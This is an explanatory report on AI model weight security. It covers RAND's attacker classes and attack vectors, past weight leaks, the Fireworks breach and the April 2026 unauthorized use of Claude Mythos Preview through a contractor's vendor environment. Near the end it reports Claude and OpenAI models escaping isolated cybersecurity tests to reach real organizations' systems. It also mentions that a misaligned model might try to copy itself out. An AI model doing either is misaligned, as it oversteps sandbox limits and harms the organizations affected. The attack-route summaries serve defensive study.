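# Security of AI model weights and unreleased models: access control, naming and leak pathways

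## What is being protected, and from whom?

Securing AI model weights means keeping trained AI models out of unauthorized hands. A leading model costs its developer hundreds of millions of dollars, and the result is a file that a thief could copy. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also hold models that the public may not use. Some are still in training, some run only inside the company, and some are open to a few partners. Protecting these models overlaps with protecting the files but is a separate job, because a person can use a model for months without having access to its file.

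### Weights, endpoints and keys

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between nodes in a neural network, which training repeatedly adjusts to improve the model's performance. The developer saves copies of the weights during training, and each copy is called a checkpoint.

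Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, which costs far less than training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A thief would also need the architecture, the design that the weights fit into, but might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

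Ordinary users never receive the weights file, which stays on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. The developer takes requests through an API (application programming interface), a set of network addresses, called endpoints, that other software can contact. Anthropic's *API overview* lists one endpoint for sending a message to its Claude models, another for listing the available models, and more for files and other functions. A request to the message endpoint includes a text, a key and the name of a model. The server checks who is asking (authentication) and whether that customer may use that model (authorization). If both checks pass, the server runs the text through the weights and sends back only the answer.

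The name in the request is the model identifier. The current identifiers in Anthropic's *Models overview* are short and regular (claude-fable-5-2, claude-opus-5-5), and Anthropic ties each one to a single fixed version of a model. Knowing an identifier doesn't give an outsider access to the model as long as the authorization check works. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, publishes both the identifier and the endpoint address of Claude Mythos 5 in its documentation, though only verified organizations may use that model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5* page.

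An API key is a secret that ties a request to an account. Anthropic limits each key to one workspace within that account. OpenAI's *API Overview* tells customers to keep keys out of browser code and apps. If a server receives only a valid key, it cannot distinguish the customer from someone who copied it. Both companies also accept access tokens that expire after a short time, so a stolen token soon becomes useless.

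Customers can often reach the same model in more than one way. Claude, for example, is available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, the cloud company runs the service and checks customers through its own identity system, so Anthropic depends on that company's controls.

### What a developer holds before release

Some unreleased models are kept in a laboratory, but others may be in heavy use inside the company that developed them. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the most heavily protected AI facilities, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect that as models take over AI research, their value will come increasingly from use inside the company and less from selling access. The model most worth stealing could then be an unreleased one.

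Partner previews sit between internal use and public release, and they can give many users access to a model that is closed to the public. The main example here is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview* page lists its launch date as April 7, 2026 and describes it as a gated research preview, with priority for defensive cybersecurity. The programmer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic as having no plans to make it generally available, and named Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation among the partners in Project Glasswing, the program through which Anthropic shared it. Anthropic later extended the program to about 150 more organizations in more than fifteen countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, many of them are companies or nonprofits that maintain code that others rely on.

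A restricted model does not always have its own weights. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. Mythos is for vetted organizations, while anyone can buy Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Access to Mythos is therefore restricted through permissions and safeguards, and a thief who took Fable's weights would presumably have Mythos too.

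A training run can leave many checkpoints, each of which needs guarding. A checkpoint from before safety training lacks the refusals that the finished model has learned. RAND warns that a single extra copy in a less secure place can defeat otherwise thorough protection. It considers five environments in which a model needs guarding: training, research on the trained model, internal deployment, the public API, and on-premises deployment, where another organization runs the model on its own machines.

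Information related to a model also needs protection. Source code shows how a developer trains and serves its models. Draft announcements reveal a model's name, abilities and launch date. Thiergart and colleagues also include research findings, the data that goes into a model (which an attacker could poison) and its outputs (which a rival could use to build an imitation).

### Three kinds of loss

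People use the word "leak" for at least three different events.

One risk is theft of the weights. Moving data out of a protected system without permission is called exfiltration, and once someone has exfiltrated a weight file, the developer cannot get it back in any useful sense. Bengio and colleagues note that when developers publish a model on purpose, hosting sites can later delete their copies, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already saved the file can keep it or post it elsewhere. The same is true of a stolen file. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, describes an adversary stripping out the safeguards and redistributing the unconstrained model at scale. The developer would see none of the thief's requests to the model and could not push a fix to the stolen copy.

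Another threat is unauthorized use of a model that stays on its owner's servers. In this case the owner can still cut off access. A revoked OpenAI API key stops working within a few seconds, and a developer can also withdraw a whole model. Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 from its customers until the US government lifted export controls and approved its return for a set of US organizations. Those customers were legitimate, but withdrawing a model would also cut off intruders. The owner may also be able to review what happened, since Anthropic by default keeps data from the use of Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring, with exceptions for some customers.

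But revoking access does not take back the answers an intruder has already received. Someone who used a powerful model to find a flaw in a bank's software still knows the flaw. With enough answers, an intruder can also attempt distillation, which means training another model to imitate the first. RAND includes distillation in its study of weight theft for this reason, although the copy is approximate and the intruder never obtains the original file.

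Disclosure of information is the hardest loss to rank. Nobody can undo the leak of a draft announcement, but the information in it may stop being secret on launch day anyway. Until then, outsiders may learn from it that a model exists and where to look for it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of the techniques behind AI progress, uses the term "shelf life" for how long a technique stays valuable to whoever has it. Shelf life ranges from weeks to years, depending on how fast the field moves and how soon somebody else has the same idea.

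The study also compares a stolen technique with a stolen model file. A thief can run the file immediately, without doing any research. A technique is not something they can run, and it is of little use to anyone without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, but those who have them can use it to improve every model they build afterwards. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. An outsider who had learned of it before publication could have used it to make all their own models much more useful.

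### Why the weights come first

RAND concentrates on weights out of all these assets, partly because of what is at stake. Weights combine everything that is expensive about a model: the computing power, the data and the research that improved the training. A thief who copies them doesn't have to assemble all of that, as a rival reproducing them would, and pays only the small cost of running the model, with nobody monitoring its use.

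There are also practical reasons to focus on weights, which are easier to defend than a model's architecture or training data. A frontier model takes up terabytes, so copying it is slower and more conspicuous than copying a design document. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many engineers need to know it to do their jobs. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial sellers, so the developer never had sole control of it. Most people who use the model, including most staff, need it to answer but don't need free access to the weights file. A developer can therefore put an interface in front of the weights that lets people query the model but makes the weights difficult to copy.

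RAND limits this argument to large models whose developers intend to keep the weights private, because guarding particular copies is pointless once the weights are public. RAND also excludes sabotage and the misuse of legitimate API access.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a technique can be worth more strategically than any single model, because it confers the ability to build models. Some of the most important techniques are also simple enough to leak in conversation. The attention mechanism, which is central to nearly all current language models, could have escaped in an overheard phone call. A developer could therefore secure its weights perfectly and still lose the means of producing them. Their framework still builds on weight security, partly because weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them. A developer protects the weights to a suitable level, then adds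 measures for the techniques. Starting with the weights therefore seems right, as long as developers protect their techniques too.

### Who the adversaries are

An insider is anyone who misuses legitimate access, such as a researcher with a grievance or an engineer who wants to take something valuable to the next employer. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, though they disagreed about much else. Contractors can be insiders too. Many reach a developer's models or data through a vendor environment (systems run by an outside company), so the developer has to trust that company's hiring and security as well as its own. A partner with preview access brings a similar problem, because someone could steal or lend any of its accounts.

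Criminal groups are outsiders who mostly want money. Thiergart and colleagues point out that a government might try to acquire a model capable of automating AI research, or might settle for preventing a rival from having it. RAND adds that security is harder for developers in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. The draft standard also counts AI models as possible insiders, since a misaligned model could sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the developer's systems.

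RAND sorts human attackers by resources instead of motive. It defines five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level can probably stop attackers up to the class with the same number.

| Level | Attacker (OC) | Protected system (SL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1 is an amateur operation: one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000. | SL1 can likely stop amateurs, including experienced hackers who attack at random. |
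| 2 | OC2 is one capable professional with several weeks, up to $10,000 and their own tools, but no existing access. | SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals. |
| 3 | OC3 is ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider with far fewer resources but real access. | SL3 can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders. |
| 4 | OC4 is 100 people of varied professions with a year, up to $10 million and state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications. | SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. |
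| 5 | OC5 is 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion and access built over decades. | SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. |

Budgets grow unevenly between levels, rising a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and again from OC4 to OC5. A state attacker may operate below OC5. According to RAND, the top cyber powers can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. An AI developer can therefore be the target of a serious state operation without being any state's top priority.

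RAND's security levels first cover insiders at SL3. The SL2 threat model excludes them, and RAND says they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company could meet the whole SL2 benchmark and still have little to stop a senior researcher from stealing the weights. RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates because robust defense against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. Some measures work against both. For example, limiting what an employee can do also limits a hacker who has stolen that employee's password.

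Each level has a benchmark, a list of minimum measures that adds to the previous level's list. SL1 includes least privilege, the rule that people and programs get only the access their task needs, and only for as long as they need it. SL3 adds multiparty authorization, which requires at least two people to approve a sensitive action. SL4 adds egress limits, which cap how much data can leave a system in a given time, and confidential computing, in which protected hardware hides a program's data even from the machine's operator. RAND wants the egress limits built into hardware. SL5 requires all weights not in production use to be kept on a network with no connection to the outside world.

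RAND intends these lists for calibration, not as a certification standard, and confidence in them is lower at higher levels. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. Above SL3, they disagreed on basic questions. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

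## Have model weights ever been stolen, and by what routes could they be?

In 2024, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably a second, of a model among the best of its day. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Both findings can be true, because the leaks RAND counted seem to have started with people who held the files legitimately.

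### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

RAND identifies its cases by citing a March 2023 report in The Verge about Meta and a January 2024 report in GamesBeat about the French developer Mistral.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and sent the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week after applications opened, an anonymous user posted the weights as a torrent on the message board 4chan. Everyone who downloads a torrent can also pass pieces of the file to others, so there was no central copy for Meta to remove. The most likely source is a recipient whom Meta had approved.

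The Mistral leak was smaller. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and other users noticed that it closely resembled Mistral's. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. He said it was an old model, compressed and watermarked. RAND may have written "arguably" because the model wasn't Mistral's best, although the GamesBeat headline described its performance as close to GPT-4's.

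Neither the Meta leak nor the Mistral leak is known to have involved a break-in. The developers had allowed the files to leave their systems, and a recipient then passed them on. Whether that counts as theft depends partly on the definition. The effect on the developer was the same as if the files had been stolen from its servers, since anyone could now run the models without permission. But the leaks provide little evidence about how well Meta or Mistral secured their own servers.

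### The Fireworks breach of October 2026

The answer for 2026 is different, at least for unfinished models. Fireworks AI, a US company that runs and develops models for other businesses, confirmed on November 9, 2026 that intruders had reached some customers' data. For a limited set of accounts, the data included "secrets [keys and other credentials], datasets and incomplete models," according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese site DoNews, describes the models as unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers.

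Fireworks had two intrusions. On October 6, it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. On October 23, attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines. A day later, they used that access to reach Fireworks' development machines and run their own program there.

Accounts differ on which intrusion exposed the models. Claims Journal links them to the early October breach, while Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, links the datasets and "other AI-related data" to the second. The difference matters for defenders because the first breach started with a stolen credential and the second with a supplier's weak security. It's also unclear how much the intruders took. Fireworks confirmed unauthorized access to the weights, but that doesn't establish that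 anyone now has a working copy.

The intruders apparently came across weights while looking for access keys, and may not have wanted the weights. Fireworks connects the breaches to "LLMjacking," in which criminals steal access to language models and resell it, leaving the victim with the bill. Greig cites investigators at Google who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. LLMjacking involves using a model without authorization, not copying it, as in the outsiders' use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

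By November 2026 there was a confirmed case of outsiders breaking into a hosting company and accessing its customers' private model weights. The models were incomplete, and the breach was much less serious than the theft of a leading developer's finished model would be.

### What the lack of known thefts shows

The small number of known cases is more reassuring about some kinds of thief than others. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became public within days because the people behind them posted the files. If someone had stolen a leading model to publish it or sell it widely, the public would probably have heard, so the lack of such reports is fairly good evidence that it hasn't happened.

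The record of known cases is much weaker evidence about a government that wants to use a model quietly. Such a thief has good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer may never notice it. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most intrusions by advanced hacking groups go undiscovered for years. A count of known cases therefore underestimates attacks by the most skilled attackers in particular.

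Older espionage cases show how long such a secret can last. The export version of TETRA, a radio standard used by police forces, contained a deliberate weakness from 1995 that became public only in 2023. RAND also cites a 2017 study of software flaws known only to their finders, in which the median time before an outsider found the same flaw was five years. An attacker with a few such flaws could have stolen weights in 2024 and still be undetected in 2026.

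However, a lack of reported thefts isn't evidence of theft, and nobody outside the intelligence services can check what the experts told RAND. Weights are also harder to take unnoticed than most secrets because the files are so large. A developer has a reasonable chance of seeing that much data leave if it monitors its outgoing traffic, but if it doesn't, having seen nothing is little reassurance.

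Even after a company detects a breach, it can take weeks to learn what was exposed, as happened at Fireworks. The company's first notice, in early October, reported no sign that anyone had reached customers' accounts or models, according to 杨. A month later, with an outside forensics firm investigating, it reported that both had been exposed. A company that hasn't noticed an intrusion is in a far worse position to work out what it lost.

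Breaches of other well-guarded secrets may be a better guide to the risk than the record of weight thefts. RAND lists US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear program, Google and Microsoft among the victims of severe breaches, though all had invested heavily in security. Less sophisticated attackers than states have also succeeded. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, got into Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. AI developers are probably vulnerable too.

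### Nine categories of attack

RAND drew on cases like these to list 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. It included a vector if it found a real attack that had used it on some digital system, if several experts vouched for attacks that were not public, or if most of the experts who commented thought an emerging method was likely to work. Attackers have used the vast majority of the 38, though mostly against targets other than AI models.

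The vectors fall into nine categories. The examples below are RAND's, except for the last, which simply illustrates the category.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A fix had existed for more than two years. |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Hackers got into Dropbox in 2012 with a password that an employee had reused and that had leaked from LinkedIn. |
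| Undermining the access control system | 4 | The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened its encryption. |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023 through an access token that covered more than intended. |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Researchers recovered one component of several OpenAI models by sending queries through the ordinary API. |
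| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Researchers worked out passwords from the sound of typing, which they picked up with a phone's microphone. |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Attackers posing as overnight janitors at a London bank installed devices that recorded what employees typed. |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Hackers entered the network of the retailer Target through its heating and ventilation contractor. |
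| Human intelligence | 5 | An attacker bribes an employee, or gets an accomplice hired. |

The categories overlap, and RAND uses them mainly to make the list readable.

Few of these vectors would deliver the weights on their own, so an attacker usually needs to use several in sequence. At LastPass, the intruder used the old software flaw to install a program that recorded the employee's typing, then used the captured password to open the company's sensitive files. Some vectors are useful only as steps in such a sequence. Side-channel attacks, for example, infer information from a machine's sounds, power use or radio emissions, and many experts think they are far too slow to extract a file as large as a frontier model. But an encryption key is tiny, and an attacker who learned it through a side channel could use it to decrypt weights obtained by other means.

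In *An update on our recent security incident*, Cursor, an AI coding software company and Fireworks customer, traces its breach to an access key it had issued to Fireworks. The attacker used the key to copy stored records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025. A small number of the records contained credentials that nobody had removed, and the attacker used these to get into other tools and reach archived source code and customer support data. On October 29 the attacker used another stolen credential to put a malicious program into Cursor's extension marketplace, where up to 5,000 users may have received it. Cursor doesn't list model weights among its losses, but the attacker was able to use a vendor's key to reach the company's source code without having to defeat its strongest defenses.

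The AI-specific category also includes model extraction, which, like distillation, copies a model without access to the file. The attacker tries to calculate the actual weights from the model's answers. Each answer depends on the weights and so reveals a little about them, and in principle enough answers would reveal them all. In practice, a large model has so many weights that extraction could take an enormous number of queries, and the developer might notice. The experiment on OpenAI's models recovered only one component, and whether part of a model is useful to a thief is an open question.

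The same category covers flaws in the software that AI developers use. RAND considers this software less secure than what most engineers are used to, because the field moves quickly and relies on a lot of unaudited code. One vulnerability disclosed in January 2024 let a program read data, possibly including weights, that another program had left in a graphics chip's memory.

Disconnecting a machine from the internet closes many but not all of these routes. People still have to move data in and out, often on USB drives. The security firm ESET identified 17 families of malware that had reached disconnected machines over 15 years, all with suspected links to states. One expert told RAND that classified networks with no intended link to the internet still communicated with it by accident about 300 times a year.

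### How experts scored the routes

Security teams have limited budgets and need to know which threats to prioritize, so RAND asked experts to rate how feasible each attack vector is for each of its five classes of attacker. These classes range from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of leading states (OC5). The ratings run from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high).

A score is a rough estimate of the chance that a single operation succeeds. To succeed, the target must have the weakness, and the attacker must be able to exploit it and willing to accept the cost and risk. An operation counts as a success if it gets the attacker meaningfully closer to the weights, even if other steps remain, so running code on an employee's laptop counts only if the laptop helps the attacker reach them.

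The experts assumed that the target was an average technology company with only basic, widely available protection, equivalent to SL1. If a vector consists of beating a particular defense, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assumed that the defense was in place. The scores therefore don't give the odds of stealing weights from a developer with better security. They also describe the most capable attacker in each class, which matters most at OC3, a class that includes both criminal groups and disgruntled employees.

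A low score can understate the risk, because attackers can try again. If each of 50 independent operations has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. These numbers are illustrative, since RAND doesn't translate its scores into percentages.

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, among others. Participants gave initial estimates, commented on a draft set of scores, and debated the scores at in-person workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. The final figures are a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an arithmetic average, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. RAND rejected claims that the evidence contradicted, such as that a class of attacker could not do something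 it had already done several times.

The method is reasonable for a subject with so little public data, but the results are informed judgments, not measurements. They date from 2024, when RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks could change substantially.

Opinions were closest on ordinary hacking, the first four categories in the table. They varied much more on physical break-ins, supply chains, human intelligence and unusual ways into networks. Academics study these routes less, and fewer attackers use them. Opinions were also closer on attackers up to OC3 than on states, as one would expect if the best evidence on states is secret.

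Some of the widest differences were over side-channel attacks and access to large numbers of zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A single zero-day sells on the open market for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so nobody doubts that attackers have some, but there is disagreement about who has dozens. RAND notes that Chinese law requires people who find such flaws to tell the state before they tell the company responsible, which would give the government a steady supply. The number matters because several layers of protection can stop an attacker who has two zero-days, but perhaps not one who has fifty.

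Most experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible AI-specific attacks were. Their answers about model extraction ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". This uncertainty is uncomfortable for developers because they sell access to the interface that such an attack would use.

The experts shared a concern about insiders, who can be involved in several categories of attack. Bribery belongs under human intelligence, but an employee can also misuse a credential, carry out a device or point an outsider to a badly protected server. Screening new staff addresses only a small part of this risk.

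RAND uses these scores to set its security levels, each of which is matched to a class of attacker. A defense against a vector generally first appears at the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 for that vector. Eight of the 38 vectors score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. A company could reasonably ignore those eight only if it is worried about criminals and not states.

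RAND gives several reasons why the scores may be too low. States probably have methods that no outside expert knows about. An analyst may also judge an attack too expensive because the tools cost half a million dollars to develop, when a state that already owns the tools would pay only to reuse them.

### The forgotten copy

Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another, because an attacker can choose where to attack. A developer might encrypt its weights, guard the building and check every login, and still lose the model because a researcher forgot to delete a temporary copy.

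Ordinary work creates such copies. Training leaves checkpoints behind, teams make backups, and researchers copy a model to a convenient machine for an experiment. The security team may not know about these copies and so can't protect them. RAND's examples involve data other than model weights. Attackers stole Uber's user records from backups in a less secure part of its systems. A thief who stole a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop got copies of records on 17.5 million veterans and service members.

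Suppose a thief has a 1 percent chance of stealing the well-guarded main copy of a model and, independently, a 30 percent chance of stealing a forgotten one. The chance that the thief gets at least one copy is 1 − (0.99 × 0.70), or about 31 percent. Spending heavily to make the main copy impossible to steal would lower that only to 30 percent, while finding and deleting the forgotten copy would lower it to 1 percent.

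When several defenses protect one copy of the weights, an attacker has to get past each of them, so an extra layer helps even when the others are good. But a second copy gives the attacker a way around all of them, and so does emergency access. Experts told RAND that some companies let certain people in administration or legal departments bypass the normal controls, sometimes with access to every relevant encryption key. Some of those people have little technical training, which makes them attractive targets.

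The first remedy is to find every copy of the weights, keep them on a small number of monitored systems, and delete the rest. RAND places this at SL2, well below the level meant to stop states, and considers it a precondition for many other controls. It is effective only for copies the developer can reach. Meta could not delete LLaMA from an approved researcher's computer, and Mistral depended on every employee of its customer who could open the file not to leak it.

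## How did outsiders get to use Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to chosen partners. Members of a private online group reportedly began using it the same day. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group reportedly got in by using that person's access and correctly guessing where the model was. Nobody has reported that the group copied the weights.

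### A launch for defenders only

Anthropic kept the model from the public because it worried that the model could power cyberattacks if software makers didn't get to test it first, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). In Anthropic's own tests, the model found thousands of zero-days across every major operating system and browser, and wrote working programs to exploit them. One of these programs combined four flaws to escape a browser's protections, which would normally take experts months, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

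Project Glasswing started with 11 outside launch partners, including Cisco, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, and about 40 other organizations. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The plan depended on keeping attackers from using the model at all, because someone looking for zero-days needs only the model's answers.

### The reported chain

Bloomberg first reported the outsiders' access on April 21, two weeks after the launch. Nearly everything public about how they got it comes from that report. Other outlets mostly summarized it, so they add little independent confirmation.

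Bloomberg relied on a person familiar with the matter. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg also viewed documentation, and screenshots and a live demonstration supported the person's account. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model that day, but weaker evidence of how or when its members first got in. Most outlets date the first access to the day of the announcement, though eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) puts the access "just days after" the limited release in one sentence and the first use at launch in another.

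The group met in a private channel on the chat service Discord, where members collected information about unreleased AI models. *Mythos* (Kyars, 2026) reconstructs the chain of events from public reporting. Members apparently used bots and other ordinary tools to search for clues, including some that companies had accidentally exposed on code-sharing sites such as GitHub.

One member worked for a company that Anthropic had hired. According to Kyars, this person already had legitimate access to systems for evaluating Anthropic's models.

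The group also knew something about how Anthropic named its models and where it put them. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that knowledge came from data that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The members used it to guess correctly where Mythos Preview was, and the vendor environment let them use the model.

On this account, the group needed both the contractor's credentials and a correct guess about where the new model was. The contractor apparently didn't know the location, and an outsider who guessed it would presumably have had no valid credentials.

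The contractor's account could probably do more than the contractor's work required, which least privilege is meant to prevent. If the job had included testing Mythos Preview, the contractor would have known how to reach it, and nobody would have needed to guess.

### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic said publicly that it was investigating a claim that someone had accessed Mythos Preview without permission through a vendor environment. It said it had no evidence that the activity had affected its core systems or spread beyond that environment.

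Anthropic confirmed less than many headlines implied. It acknowledged the report and the kind of place where the access had supposedly happened. Strictly speaking, it didn't confirm that outsiders had used the model. It also didn't confirm that a contractor had helped, that the group had drawn on the Mercor data, or that anyone had guessed a location.

Futurism reported that the company had found no evidence of any unauthorized access to Mythos. Other outlets carried only a narrower statement about core systems and the vendor environment. That statement is safer to rely on because several outlets give it in nearly the same words.

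Anthropic also made the statement early in its investigation, and may have checked all the relevant logs by then or only begun to check them. A similar early assurance at Fireworks lasted only a month.

As of early December 2026, Anthropic doesn't appear to have published any findings about how outsiders got to use Claude Mythos Preview in April. It did publish the results of a separate investigation in July. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got out of isolated cybersecurity tests and reached the systems of real organizations, including a production database in one case. Anthropic began that review on July 23, after OpenAI had disclosed similar break-ins by its own models. The review covered the models' actions during tests and doesn't explain the April access.

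No outlet has named the vendor, and Anthropic hasn't said how many people used the model or when their access ended.

### Where the accounts conflict

The reports differ most on how the group reached the model. The Next Web reports that members guessed its web address. *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) quotes Shane Fry of RunSafe Security, who understood that the users had got in "by just changing a model name." Fry was an outside commentator and gave no source for this.

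Guessing the model's location and changing a model identifier could be two descriptions of the same act. Anthropic's public API serves every model from one endpoint, and the identifier selects the model. If the vendor environment worked the same way, a contractor whose software already sent requests to an older model could have replaced its identifier with a new one. A journalist might reasonably describe that as guessing the model's location. But if each model had its own web page or address there, the group would have had to guess the address. Kyars found no credible public source that gives the real address or identifier, so outsiders can't tell which description is correct.

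The sources disagree more seriously about whose credentials the group used. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they belonged to the member who worked as a contractor. Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool* (2026) reports that the group exploited shared accounts and API keys that belonged to authorized contractors. Security Boulevard credits Bloomberg with this detail, but the other summaries of the same Bloomberg report don't include it. The detail may be true, but a single secondhand mention is weak evidence for it.

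If one contractor lent out a personal account, an investigator could identify its owner from Anthropic's logs, and closing the account would end the access. If many people shared the account, the logs wouldn't be enough to identify who had passed on the password or key, so someone would still have to find that out. Closing the account would also lock out everyone who used it for legitimate work.

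Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the contractor reached the model first and then opened it to colleagues, while other outlets present the guess as the group's joint work. In both accounts, at least one person seems to have misused legitimate access, which makes that person an insider.

Commentators also disagree about whose controls failed. The Next Web calls the incident as much a vendor security failure as a model governance failure, and says the group exploited a gap between Anthropic's controls and the vendor's. Kyars attributes the failure to authorization. A correct guess of the model's location should have produced an error message, but the system seems to have given permission to the vendor environment or the evaluation account as a whole, so anyone inside who knew where the model was could use it.

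Kyars's explanation fits the reported facts better. Poor security at the vendor could explain how outsiders came to use a contractor's account, but not why that account had access to a model the contractor apparently knew nothing about. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic or the vendor set the account's permissions. Kyars also relies on the same news reports as everyone else, so the argument about authorization would be much weaker if Bloomberg's source was wrong about the guess.

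The source also said that the group had access to a number of other unreleased Anthropic models, according to The Decoder. If so, the fault probably wasn't just one wrong setting in a hurried launch, because the same account, or others like it, could reach several models that it shouldn't have. But the claim rests on the source's word, since the published descriptions of the screenshots and demonstration concern only Mythos Preview, and Anthropic didn't address other models in its statement.

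### What the group did with the model

According to the reports, the users sent requests to a model running on somebody else's servers and received answers. This was unauthorized use, not theft of the weights, so Anthropic or the vendor could still cut them off. The word "leaked" in the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article could wrongly suggest that they had a copy of the model.

The group had used the model regularly since launch day and still had access when Bloomberg published its report two weeks later. Anthropic hasn't said whether it knew about the group's access before Bloomberg asked.

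According to the source, the group's members were curious and wanted to play around with new models, and had no interest in causing damage. They reportedly used Mythos Preview for tasks like building simple websites and didn't ask it to do any cybersecurity work. If that is accurate, the direct harm was small, since the answers were of little use to an attacker.

Tom's Hardware gives another reason for the simple tasks: the group didn't want Anthropic to notice. Both explanations could be true. A system that monitors for hacking requests wouldn't flag a request for a website, so an intruder who avoids the model's dangerous abilities can be hard to catch from their requests alone. The developer also has to check who is making the requests and whether they should have access to the model.

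The claim that the group used the model harmlessly comes from someone speaking for or about the group, and Anthropic is probably the only party that could check it against request records. The Next Web points out that good intentions are no safeguard when a model can write working attacks by itself, and a criminal who found the same route first could have used it. There is no public evidence that one did.

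The incident may have harmed Anthropic's reputation more than any computer systems. An expert quoted on the website of RUSI, a British defense and security think tank, called the attempt "unsophisticated" and its success "a humiliation" for a company that presents itself as the responsible developer. According to The Next Web, the incident also complicated Anthropic's lawsuit against the US Department of Defense, which had blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk. Anthropic's case relied partly on the argument that it rigorously controlled access to its most capable models.

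### Was it bound to happen?

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at the software security company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that "it was bound to happen." By his count, Anthropic had admitted only about 40 companies, but thousands of people at those companies probably had access. He said each new member of the group made unauthorized use more likely.

A developer can trust nearly everyone it admits to a model and still expect a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 people can use the model and each independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of letting an outsider in. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent. With 200 people, it would be about 18 percent.

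However, Lindner's argument doesn't fit this incident very well. The group reportedly got in through a contractor working for Anthropic, and no one has reported that an employee of a Glasswing partner let them in. If the contractor never had permission to use Mythos Preview but could reach it from the vendor environment, Anthropic could have had the same problem even if it had shared the model with no partners. A calculation like the one above should therefore include everyone whose account can access the model, and a developer with loose permissions may not know how many people that is.

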